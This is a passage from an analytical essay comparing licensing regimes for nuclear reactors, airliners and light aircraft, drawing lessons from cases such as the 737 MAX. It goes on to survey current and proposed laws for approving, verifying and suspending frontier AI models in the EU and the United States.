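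The Onagawa plant, which had the same regulator and was closer to the epicenter, survived a wave of about 13 meters. Its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea after its engineers argued for a large margin. In this case, the company's choices mattered more than the license in determining whether a plant melted down or shut down safely.

Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is independent of the industry ministry. All operators had to meet new standards before restarting their reactors. In 2024 the new authority refused for the first time under these rules to let a reactor restart. The reactor was at Tsuruga, and the authority could not rule out an active fault under the building.

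### The American reforms since 2025

The United States is speeding up reactor licensing. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on requests to keep an existing one running. He also told the agency to finish revising its regulations by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. Under a separate order, the Department of Energy can authorize certain test reactors itself. This reduces coverage, c, because those reactors no longer need an NRC license.

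Two earlier findings give some reason for concern. Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had severe safety problems about three times as often as others. And if we apply Benson's estimate to a cut from 82 months to 18, low-level incidents would rise by about 80 percent:

(18 / 82)^(−0.4) ≈ 1.83

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Many of the old reviews lasted as long as construction did, and part of that time went to lawsuits or to waiting for money. The NRC could probably cut much of the delay without reviewing anything less carefully, especially if it reviews a standard design once and then approves copies. Slow licensing also leads to deaths from air pollution, because coal plants keep running in the meantime. These deaths are part of the added risk, a, which may be large for nuclear power.

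No one can yet measure how the new reviews affect safety. A power reactor takes years to build, so none that the NRC licensed under the new deadlines has an operating record. The existing reactors got their licenses before the reforms began, so the new reviews are not reflected in the latest incident figures, in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), or in the NRC's yearly assessment of plants. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that the assessment for 2025 put five of the 95 operating reactors in the second of its five performance categories.

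The effects of a change in how the NRC supervises existing reactors could show up sooner, but not quickly. Precursors averaged 7.4 a year in 2015–2024. If weaker supervision raised the average by half, to about 11, it would take around five years of data to have a good chance of noticing. A single year with 11 would not be enough, because even with no change in the average, chance would produce 11 or more about one year in eight. A change in the rate of meltdowns would take far longer to detect. At the calculated rate of 2 in 100,000 per reactor per year, 95 reactors would have one meltdown about every 500 years, or about every 260 if the reforms doubled the risk.

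## Aircraft certification: failures too rare to test and learning from crashes

An aircraft license, like a reactor license, relies on engineers' calculations of risks too small to measure beforehand. But airliners have crashed far more often than reactors have melted down, so researchers can compare what engineers predicted with what happened.

### What a manufacturer has to show

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, by issuing a type certificate, before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The company then spends several years on calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. Separate licenses cover the factory, each finished aircraft, the airline, its pilots and its mechanics.

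Even a simple-looking test involves many judgments. To certify a new engine, testers fire birds into it from a cannon at 200 knots, aiming at the spot where the impact should do the most damage. *Watching the Watchmaker*, by the sociologist John Downer (2009), describes the disagreements over that speed. Critics wanted 250 knots because aircraft often hit birds at more than 200. The FAA replied that a faster bird would put less stress on the blades, because each blade would cut off a smaller slice of it. The pilots' association doubted that this was proven.

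The FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. It appoints experienced company engineers to oversee tests and approve calculations on its behalf, partly to save money and partly because its own staff don't know the technology well enough. In 1989, an internal review found that the FAA had delegated practically all the certification work on the 747-400's flight management system to Boeing. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these appointees per FAA certification employee rose from about 3 to 11. Downer concludes that the FAA mostly assesses the people who build aircraft, and assesses the aircraft only indirectly. If so, the gate effect, g, depends heavily on whether those people are competent and candid.

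### The billion-hour target

Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the worse a failure's effect would be, the rarer the failure must be. This applies to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft, such as a complete loss of steering, regardless of which combination of faults causes them.

| Class | Effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
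| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Pilots can't be relied on to cope, or a few people are seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The one-in-a-billion target dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that total was impractical, so they guessed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share, or one in a billion flight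 hours.

This target is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a failure this rare has about a 10 percent chance of occurring in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 conditions occurred at the highest acceptable frequency, the same fleet would have about nine crashes.

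The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability alone as proof of safety. A calculation that puts a catastrophic failure below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, the aircraft must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that fault is.

There is also a limit on how likely a hidden fault can be, which the guidance illustrates with an example. A backup part breaks 4 times per million hours, and nobody notices until mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken can therefore reach 4 in 1,000. If the main part fails once in 10 million hours, both will be broken together about 4 times in 10 billion hours, which is within the target. The design is still unacceptable, because the chance of a hidden fault of this kind may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Inspecting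 the backup every 250 hours would bring the chance down to the limit.

The calculation leaves out pilots' mistakes because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put numbers on them. But a manufacturer can assume that pilots will respond correctly to a failure, as long as the response doesn't take exceptional skill or strength. If this assumption is wrong, the manufacturer may classify the failure as less severe than it is, and will then apply too lax a standard in the rest of the analysis.

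### Why no test can confirm the target

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion failure-free hours to conclude with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 1,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a test program with ten aircraft flying at the same rate would need 100,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking how long a system that has never failed will go on working. An observer who starts out with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at:

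P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of a billion more is about one in a million. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion failure-free hours already observed. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after testing for 1,000 must have been nearly as confident before the test began.

Engineers can avoid this problem for mechanical and electrical parts by duplicating them and multiplying their probabilities of failure together, as reactor designers do. Two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, unless one cause disables both. In June 1982, for example, volcanic ash near Java stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 within minutes, though the crew restarted them in time. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) argues that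 relying on duplicated parts generally leads regulators to imperfect predictions of this kind.

### Software that cannot be tested enough

Duplication doesn't help against a mistake in a program, because two copies will make the same mistake at the same moment. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

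Programmers correct the errors they find during testing, so a program should become more reliable as testing continues. Butler and Finelli asked whether this trend could be extrapolated to the required level, using other researchers' experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of a wrong answer per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent as testers removed errors. A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, so to meet the target it may fail only about 3 times per million billion inputs. If the trend had continued, reaching that target would have required removing 23 errors, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

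Testing finds fewer faults as it goes on because those that cause frequent errors show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each of these faults is harmless in practice, but a program may contain many of them.

A manufacturer could have two teams write separate versions of a program and compare their outputs during flight. Experiments show that this makes failures rarer, but by much less than multiplying the two failure probabilities would suggest, because both programs fail on some of the same hard inputs. The manufacturer could also prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something that happens in flight. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design systems simply enough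 to make proofs and reliability calculations practical.

The FAA accepts that complex systems cannot be tested exhaustively, so it relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process for writing requirements, checking them and tracing them through to the finished program. The process is stricter where an error could do more harm. It is hard to show, however, that a disciplined process produces software this reliable. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row give 92 percent, and it takes 98 to reach 99 percent.

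A program can still be good enough, even though these arguments show that nobody can know that beforehand. Airliners steered by computers have flown hundreds of millions of hours since the 1980s, and software errors have caused very few of their crashes. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that some products with complex software turned out to be extremely reliable, which users learned by running a great many copies for years.

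### How airliners became reliable anyway

Airliners have achieved such reliability, which is puzzling if neither tests nor calculations can establish it. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) attributes it to long experience with slowly changing designs, combined with careful investigation of crashes.

His main example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In April 1988 a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands when about 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death, and the pilots landed the plane with everyone else aboard. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with reinforced edges, so that any tear would stop after opening one or two of them. It had tested this by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurized fuselage. It had also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights planned for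 the aircraft, without producing a major crack.

The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. Aloha's aircraft was 19 years old and had flown for years in warm, salty air, and salt water had seeped into badly glued joints. Small cracks formed at many rivets at once, then joined into one long tear that the reinforced edges could not stop. To discover this in advance, Boeing would have had to test many aircraft for decades, with every likely manufacturing defect in every climate. Downer calls such a disaster an "epistemic accident", meaning one that results from a reasonable but false belief. After investigators studied the wreck, manufacturers and airlines changed how they design and inspect fuselages.

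A test of the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, had misled its designers in much the same way. De Havilland pressurized a section of the cabin about 18,000 times before it failed, but the company had earlier overloaded the same section, which strengthened the metal around the windows and made the result too favorable. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Italy after about 1,290 flights. The wreck lay under the sea and nobody knew the cause, but the airline made some modifications and resumed flights ten weeks later. Sixteen days after that, a second Comet broke up, after about 900 flights. Investigators found only after the second crash that stress at the corners of openings in the cabin had cracked the metal.

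Accidents of this sort tend to recur until somebody understands them, so the lessons learned from each one prevent others. Those lessons apply only to aircraft that resemble the one that crashed. According to Downer, this is why manufacturers were slow to replace aluminum with newer materials that seemed better in theory. Switching meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminum ages. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

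Downer's explanation accounts well for the gap between what engineers can prove and what they have achieved, but he doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from crashes. He also accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, were avoidable. In 1972, for example, a cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 over Ontario, and the pilots barely managed to land. The FAA then knew the door was dangerous, but it let the manufacturer make changes informally rather than issuing a binding order. In 1974 the same kind of door blew off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died.

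New technology has also done better than a strict reading of Downer would suggest. The Airbus A320 replaced mechanical controls with computers in 1988, and the Boeing 787 has had a fuselage made mostly of carbon fiber since 2011. Neither change has led to a series of structural or computer failures. Both manufacturers had tried the technology on smaller parts or other aircraft first, which fits his argument. The 787's weak point was its lithium-ion batteries, which had a shorter track record. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's figure had been right, the chance of two such events was about 1 in 20,000. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing had redesigned the battery, and nobody died.

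### The accident record

Commercial aviation had 51 fatal crashes in 1929, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer's review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*. At that rate, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures safety by the chance that a passenger who boards a randomly chosen flight will be killed. He and Jan Reig Torres published these worldwide figures in 2024:

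| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by 97 percent from the first period to the last, or about 7 percent a year. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 7 fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. Deaths on board rose in 2025. A regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January, and an Air India 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June. These two crashes alone killed 305 people aboard the airliners.

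The midair collision over Washington killed 64 people on the jet, raising the American total since 2010 from two deaths to 66. A better type certificate would have done little to prevent the collision.

### What design approval can take credit for

Type certification was already compulsory in 1968, so its existence alone can't explain a fall that began afterwards. Stricter certification rules may explain part of the fall, but so may better engines, better weather radar, flight simulators and other changes.

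The causes of accidents give some idea of how much design risk remains. Downer reports that investigators identified the cause of 120 of the 163 major accidents in 1982–1991. They blamed the aircraft's design or systems for 12.5 percent of these and human error for 71.7 percent, so even a perfect review of designs would have prevented only about one in eight. The percentages leave out the crashes that certification had already prevented, so they don't show that it contributes little. The two categories also overlap, since a confusing cockpit leads pilots into mistakes that investigators may blame on the pilots.

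Airlines almost everywhere fly Boeing and Airbus aircraft with type certificates from the same American and European authorities. Yet Barnett and Reig Torres found that in 2018–2022 the risk per boarding in the least safe group of countries was more than 30 times the risk in the safest. Some of this difference comes from older aircraft, small propeller planes and difficult airports. Most of the rest must come from how airlines train pilots and maintain aircraft, and from how strictly governments supervise them. A type certificate from a strict authority evidently doesn't make an aircraft safe if a careless airline flies it.

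Within one country, it is hard to say how much each cause contributed to safety, because the causes work together. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The FAA then adopted an operating rule requiring large airliners to carry an instrument that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer. An engineer had invented the instrument before the crash, investigators showed that it was needed, the FAA required it, and pilots learned to obey it. Without any one of these, the improvement would have been smaller or later, so if each were credited with the difference it made, the credits would add up to more than the total improvement.

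The effect of pilot licensing is no easier to isolate. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, Congress raised the experience that most new airline pilots need to 1,500 hours. U.S. airlines then went almost 16 years without another crash on that scale. But both pilots in the Buffalo crash had well over 1,500 hours, so the new minimum would not have barred either of them from flying. Other changes after the crash, such as better training for stalls and stricter limits on working hours, are at least as plausible an explanation.

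### Amateur-built aircraft

Americans can build their own aircraft without a type certificate. The FAA or its authorized representative inspects the finished aircraft, and the owner must test-fly it away from populated areas for a set number of hours, usually 25 to 40. These aircraft are the closest available comparison group for studying the effect of design approval.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, studied them in 2012. Amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10 percent of the private and other non-airline fleet. In 2011 they had about 15 percent of that fleet's accidents and 21 percent of its fatal ones. The rate of fatal accidents per aircraft was therefore about 2.4 times the rate for the others:

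(0.21 / 0.10) / (0.79 / 0.90) ≈ 2.4

If type certification explained the whole difference, it would remove 58 percent of the risk of a fatal accident. Amateur-built aircraft fly fewer hours a year than factory-built ones. If they fly half as many, their fatal accident rate per flight hour is 4.8 times as high, and the reduction would be 79 percent.

Certification surely doesn't explain the whole difference, because the pilots and their flights differ too. Owners of amateur-built aircraft fly mostly for pleasure, and some of the designs are fast or meant for aerobatics. The rest of the fleet is also used for business flights with professional crews and lessons with an instructor aboard. Many accidents also happen when a pilot doesn't yet know the aircraft. In 2011, 224 amateur-built aircraft had accidents, 14 of them on the first flight by an owner who had bought the aircraft secondhand. A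 factory-built aircraft can also be unfamiliar to a new owner, but it behaves like thousands of others, and an instructor who knows the model is easy to find.

The most common accidents were engine failures and losses of control, while structural failures were rare. Certification could plausibly have prevented some of the engine failures, since it requires fuel system tests that amateurs may skip. Many amateurs also install certified engines and copy features from certified aircraft, so their aircraft are safer than they would be without certification. Comparing them with certified aircraft therefore understates the benefit of certification, but this bias is probably smaller than the opposite one from pilots and missions. A reasonable guess is that certification and factory production together remove a third to a half of the risk in light aircraft.

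Fatal accidents in amateur-built aircraft have become less common since the study, according to the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents their builders. In 2014 the FAA began to allow a qualified second pilot on early test flights, and the association has promoted better training and test plans. The trend suggests that builders can remove much of the excess risk without a type certificate. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2025, factories can sell larger and faster light aircraft without a type certificate after declaring that the aircraft meet an industry standard. Researchers may soon be able to make a better comparison, between these aircraft and certified ones of similar size flown by similar pilots.

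### Commuter airlines under stricter rules

Until the 1990s, American airlines that flew scheduled services in aircraft with 30 seats or fewer followed looser rules than the large airlines. After several crashes, the FAA ordered those flying aircraft with 10 to 30 seats to adopt most of the large airlines' rules by March 1997. They had to improve training, employ dispatchers to share responsibility for each flight, and change some equipment. The order tightened the airline's license more than the aircraft's, so it offers evidence about regulating airline operations, which type certification doesn't cover.

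In the official statistics, the accident rate for commuter airlines rose from 0.4 per 100,000 flight hours in 1996 to 3.8 in 1999, largely because the definition of the category had changed. Most of the airlines had moved into the large-airline category, so the hours flown in the commuter category fell from about 2.8 million to 340,000, while the number of accidents rose only from 11 to 13. The remaining airlines flew aircraft with fewer than ten seats, many of them in Alaska, where flying is unusually dangerous.

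A fair comparison would follow the airlines that changed category. Their accidents did become rare, but commuter accidents had already fallen by about half before the deadline, from 23 in 1992 to 11 in 1996, even though the airlines were flying more. Some companies were improving in anticipation of the rules, which would count as induced safety, i, but new aircraft and pressure from the large airlines whose brands they flew under may also have improved safety. After 1997, many also replaced their 19-seat propeller planes with 50-seat jets. Because of the earlier decline and the change in aircraft, there is no clean way to measure what the rule itself added.

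The stricter rules didn't prevent every crash of the kind they targeted. In 2003 a 19-seat aircraft crashed on takeoff in Charlotte, North Carolina, killing all 21 people aboard. Mechanics had misadjusted its controls, and the airline had loaded it using FAA-approved average passenger weights that were too low. The rules also made small aircraft more expensive to run. When airlines dropped routes as a result, some passengers drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. The resulting road deaths count toward the added risk, a.

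### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and Boeing has produced new versions of it ever since. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as a modification of the older design. The MAX had larger engines mounted farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose automatically when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

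The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single broken sensor could make it repeatedly push the nose down when it should not. The ban on single faults applies only to catastrophic failures, and Boeing had classed this one as less severe, rating it major in normal flight and hazardous in extreme maneuvers. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to counteract it within about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also analyzed the failure in isolation, although a broken sensor would set off several confusing alarms at the same time.

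By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. During flight tests that year, Boeing made MCAS far more powerful and let it operate at low speeds, but the FAA staff who decided on pilot training did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived those FAA staff. The deception led to MCAS being left out of the pilots' manual.

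The license had given Boeing a reason to play down the change. If the FAA had required simulator training for the MAX, Boeing would have owed one customer, Southwest Airlines, $1 million per aircraft. A regulator that demands much more for a new design than for a modified one rewards companies for calling a design modified. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, notes that regulators can never define exactly what counts as a light modification. He sees stable designs as the foundation of aviation safety, but with the MAX, the wish to preserve one contributed to two crashes.

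On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor activated the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for an uncontrolled stabilizer, the part of the tail that MCAS moved. In December its staff estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to 15.4 more fatal crashes and some 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft.

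If we spread those crashes over 45 years at 3,000 flight hours a year per aircraft, the rate is about 24 times the limit for a catastrophic failure:

15.4 / (4,800 × 45 × 3,000) ≈ 2.4 in 100 million hours

The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. Fewer than 400 had been delivered, and the FAA's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance of another crash among them within a year. The estimate again relied on an assumption about pilots, that 99 of every 100 crews would now respond correctly.

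The MAX's flight record suggested a much higher risk. The aircraft had made perhaps 300,000 flights before the Lion Air crash and would have made about 400,000 more in another year of service. At one crash per 300,000 flights, we would expect more than one further crash in that year. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, and the warning to pilots should have lowered the risk. But a crash so early in an aircraft's service is strong evidence against a calculation that it will almost never crash.

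Nineteen weeks after the first crash, on March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The pilots had followed part of the procedure but still could not regain control. China grounded the MAX the next day, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once per event and can't overpower the pilots, and the FAA required simulator training. Before the grounding, the MAX had crashed about four times per million flights. By the end of 2025, it had made several million more flights without a fatal crash, whereas at the old rate there would have been at least ten. Withdrawing the license and forcing a redesign therefore removed nearly all of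 this hazard. The monitoring effect, m, was close to zero between the two crashes and very high after the second.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf. The FAA carried out part of this law in its 2024 guidance on failures by asking manufacturers to document how quickly they assume pilots will respond. The FAA has certified too few new designs since then for anyone to measure whether the reforms have made them safer.

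They didn't prevent a more basic failure in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX over Oregon because workers had left out the bolts that hold it in place. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside it were empty. Downer finds this more worrying than an exotic failure, because fastening bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. He also considers the design errors behind the two MAX crashes avoidable. A reviewer who knew what the test pilot knew could have classed the MCAS failure correctly, and the ban on single faults would then have stopped the design.

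### The gains that needed crashes

The Comet, the DC-10 and the MAX each had a type certificate or its British equivalent, and each needed a second serious failure before anyone fixed the fault. The same happened with the rudder of the older 737. One crashed in Colorado in 1991, and investigators could not determine why. Another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. Investigators found the cause only after the pilots of a third 737 regained control in 1996 and landed with the evidence intact.

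Suppose lessons from accidents account for half of the 39-fold improvement since 1968–1977, meaning that they and all other causes each reduced the risk by a factor of about 6.2, the square root of 39. Without those lessons, a passenger's risk today would be about one death per 2.2 million boardings, roughly the level of the late 1990s. If the lessons account for three quarters by the same measure, the risk would be about one death per 900,000 boardings, close to that of the 1980s. These shares are guesses, but half is probably too low for design faults, because many rules about metal fatigue, cargo doors, fuel tanks and flight controls followed particular crashes.

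Regulators and manufacturers could learn from crashes because design mistakes destroyed one aircraft at a time. The worst design failures killed a few hundred people, usually left wreckage to examine, and gave regulators a chance to ground the rest of the fleet. If a product's first serious failure could kill millions, most of those lessons would not be available before the catastrophe, so the benefit of licensing it would be closer to what aircraft certification achieves before an aircraft enters service.

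## What a frontier AI license would cover, when it would apply and whether it could be withdrawn

An airliner needs a type certificate before it carries passengers, which is when most of the danger to the public begins. A frontier model can be dangerous before its release. Its developer trains it with an enormous amount of computing power, tests it, and often uses it inside the company. The developer then sells access over the internet or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, for anyone to download. A license could be required for any of these steps, and the choice of step determines which accidents it could prevent.

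### Permission to release, to train or to operate

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave three reasons why frontier AI models need special regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a widely used model, and a model can spread quickly beyond their control. The paper's 24 contributors, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Among other remedies, they considered requiring a license to release a frontier model, and possibly to develop one.

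They also proposed minimum standards, under which a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine whether the developer released the model freely, released it with extra safeguards or held it back. The developer would reconsider that decision if new information emerged after release.

A license to release a model works like drug approval, in that reviewers can test the finished product. But by then the developer may have been running the model internally for some time, and someone could already have stolen the weights.

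A license to train comes earlier, like a reactor's construction permit. There is no model to test yet, so the regulator must judge the security of the developer's data centers, its plans for stopping training if something goes wrong, and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. Anderljung and colleagues listed risk assessment before training among the stricter standards that frontier models might need, but they called such practices "nascent".

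A license to operate covers the company, as a bank charter or an airline's certificate does. The regulator examines the company's staff, security and testing year after year and can intervene between releases. But it has to assume that a competent company builds safe models, much as the FAA relies on the competence of the people who build aircraft.

Regulators can combine these designs, as American regulators did with construction permits and operating licenses for reactors.

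### The conditions for approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell worked out what has made approval regulation feasible for drugs and asked whether frontier AI has the same features. They found serious gaps but stressed that better policies or changes in the industry could close them.

A drug is an identifiable product because it stays the same molecule after approval, whereas an AI model can change considerably. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) can alter the model's behavior, as can the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. The regulator must then decide which changes create a new product. Incident reports are also harder to pool, because a failure in one version may reveal little about another.

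**Known firms.** The industry comes closer to meeting this condition than any of the others. After the November 2026 elections, The National Law Review reported that House Democratic committee leaders had asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. A regulator could easily keep track of five companies. Carpenter and Ezell expected high training costs to keep the number small, but warned that cheaper methods could let in many smaller developers. Far more businesses build products on these models, and they often lack the information to test them properly.

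**Measurable risk.** Drug reviewers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur from large numbers of patients. Nobody has a comparable list of AI catastrophes, let alone their frequencies. Carpenter and Ezell considered this perhaps the greatest obstacle. A license can't guarantee that the tests it requires will be informative. Carpenter and Ezell compared red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior, with the stress tests that financial regulators run. Before the 2008 crisis, such stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

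Tests of AI models are harder to observe than drug trials. Hospitals, statisticians and the FDA all know when a trial is under way, but an AI developer can test a model on its own computers without anyone outside knowing. Developers also document their tests inconsistently. Government officials have recently tested some American models before release, which helps, but they have far less access than bank regulators, who receive hundreds or thousands of figures from each bank every quarter. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

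To enforce a license, the regulator must be able to find unlicensed models and stop them. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the owners of large data centers could probably detect it. This works only where the owners cooperate, and a laboratory backed by a foreign government may have no reason to cooperate.

### Current law and the American proposals

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It can release the model without the Commission's consent, but the Commission can run its own tests and demand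 that the developer restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which resembles a license to release. It would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The department could ask for the model's code, weights and training data, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill falls short of approval regulation because it sets no standard that a model must pass. A developer could release a model immediately after receiving a report that described grave dangers.

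Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would bar a large developer from training, releasing or using a frontier model without filing a statement of its names, addresses, owners and contacts. This is a license only in the loosest sense, since a developer need only file a form and pay a fee. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years.

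Most of the scrutiny would come from independent verification organizations, which the Commerce Department would license. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one, give it access to unredacted records and undergo an assessment at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

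The arrangement resembles Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, whose confidentiality made it hard for outsiders to check the evidence. The FRONTIER Act guards against part of this problem by requiring the verifier to send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The verifier can also lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The system would take a while to start, because the department would have 180 days to write its rules and the largest developers would then have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier.

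The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Renewing it would require a new finding.

Senate negotiators have discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that they were still debating how much power the government would have to block a model. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors (Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).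 The negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, 2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated its own draft law in October. It would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation, but only a federal judge could order a suspension. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

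Some Democrats would go further and require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed such a framework. A bank needs its charter before it opens, and regulators can examine the bank at any time and close it if it becomes unsafe.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Stage | Test | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers of models above 10^25 operations sold in the EU | Mainly after release, with earlier notification | Developer's own tests; the Commission can add its own | Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal |
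| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Before release | Government testing with no pass mark | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports from all developers above 10^26 operations; outside verification only for the largest | Training, internal use and release | Licensed verifier assesses safeguards | Commerce secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
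| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Design and release | Proof of reasonable precautions; possible government audits | Under negotiation, with a right to go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers of the most powerful models | Release and internal use | Registered independent evaluators | Federal judge, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Charter framework (Jayapal) | AI companies | Before and during operation, if it follows banking | Examination of the company, if it follows banking | Loss of the charter, if it follows banking |

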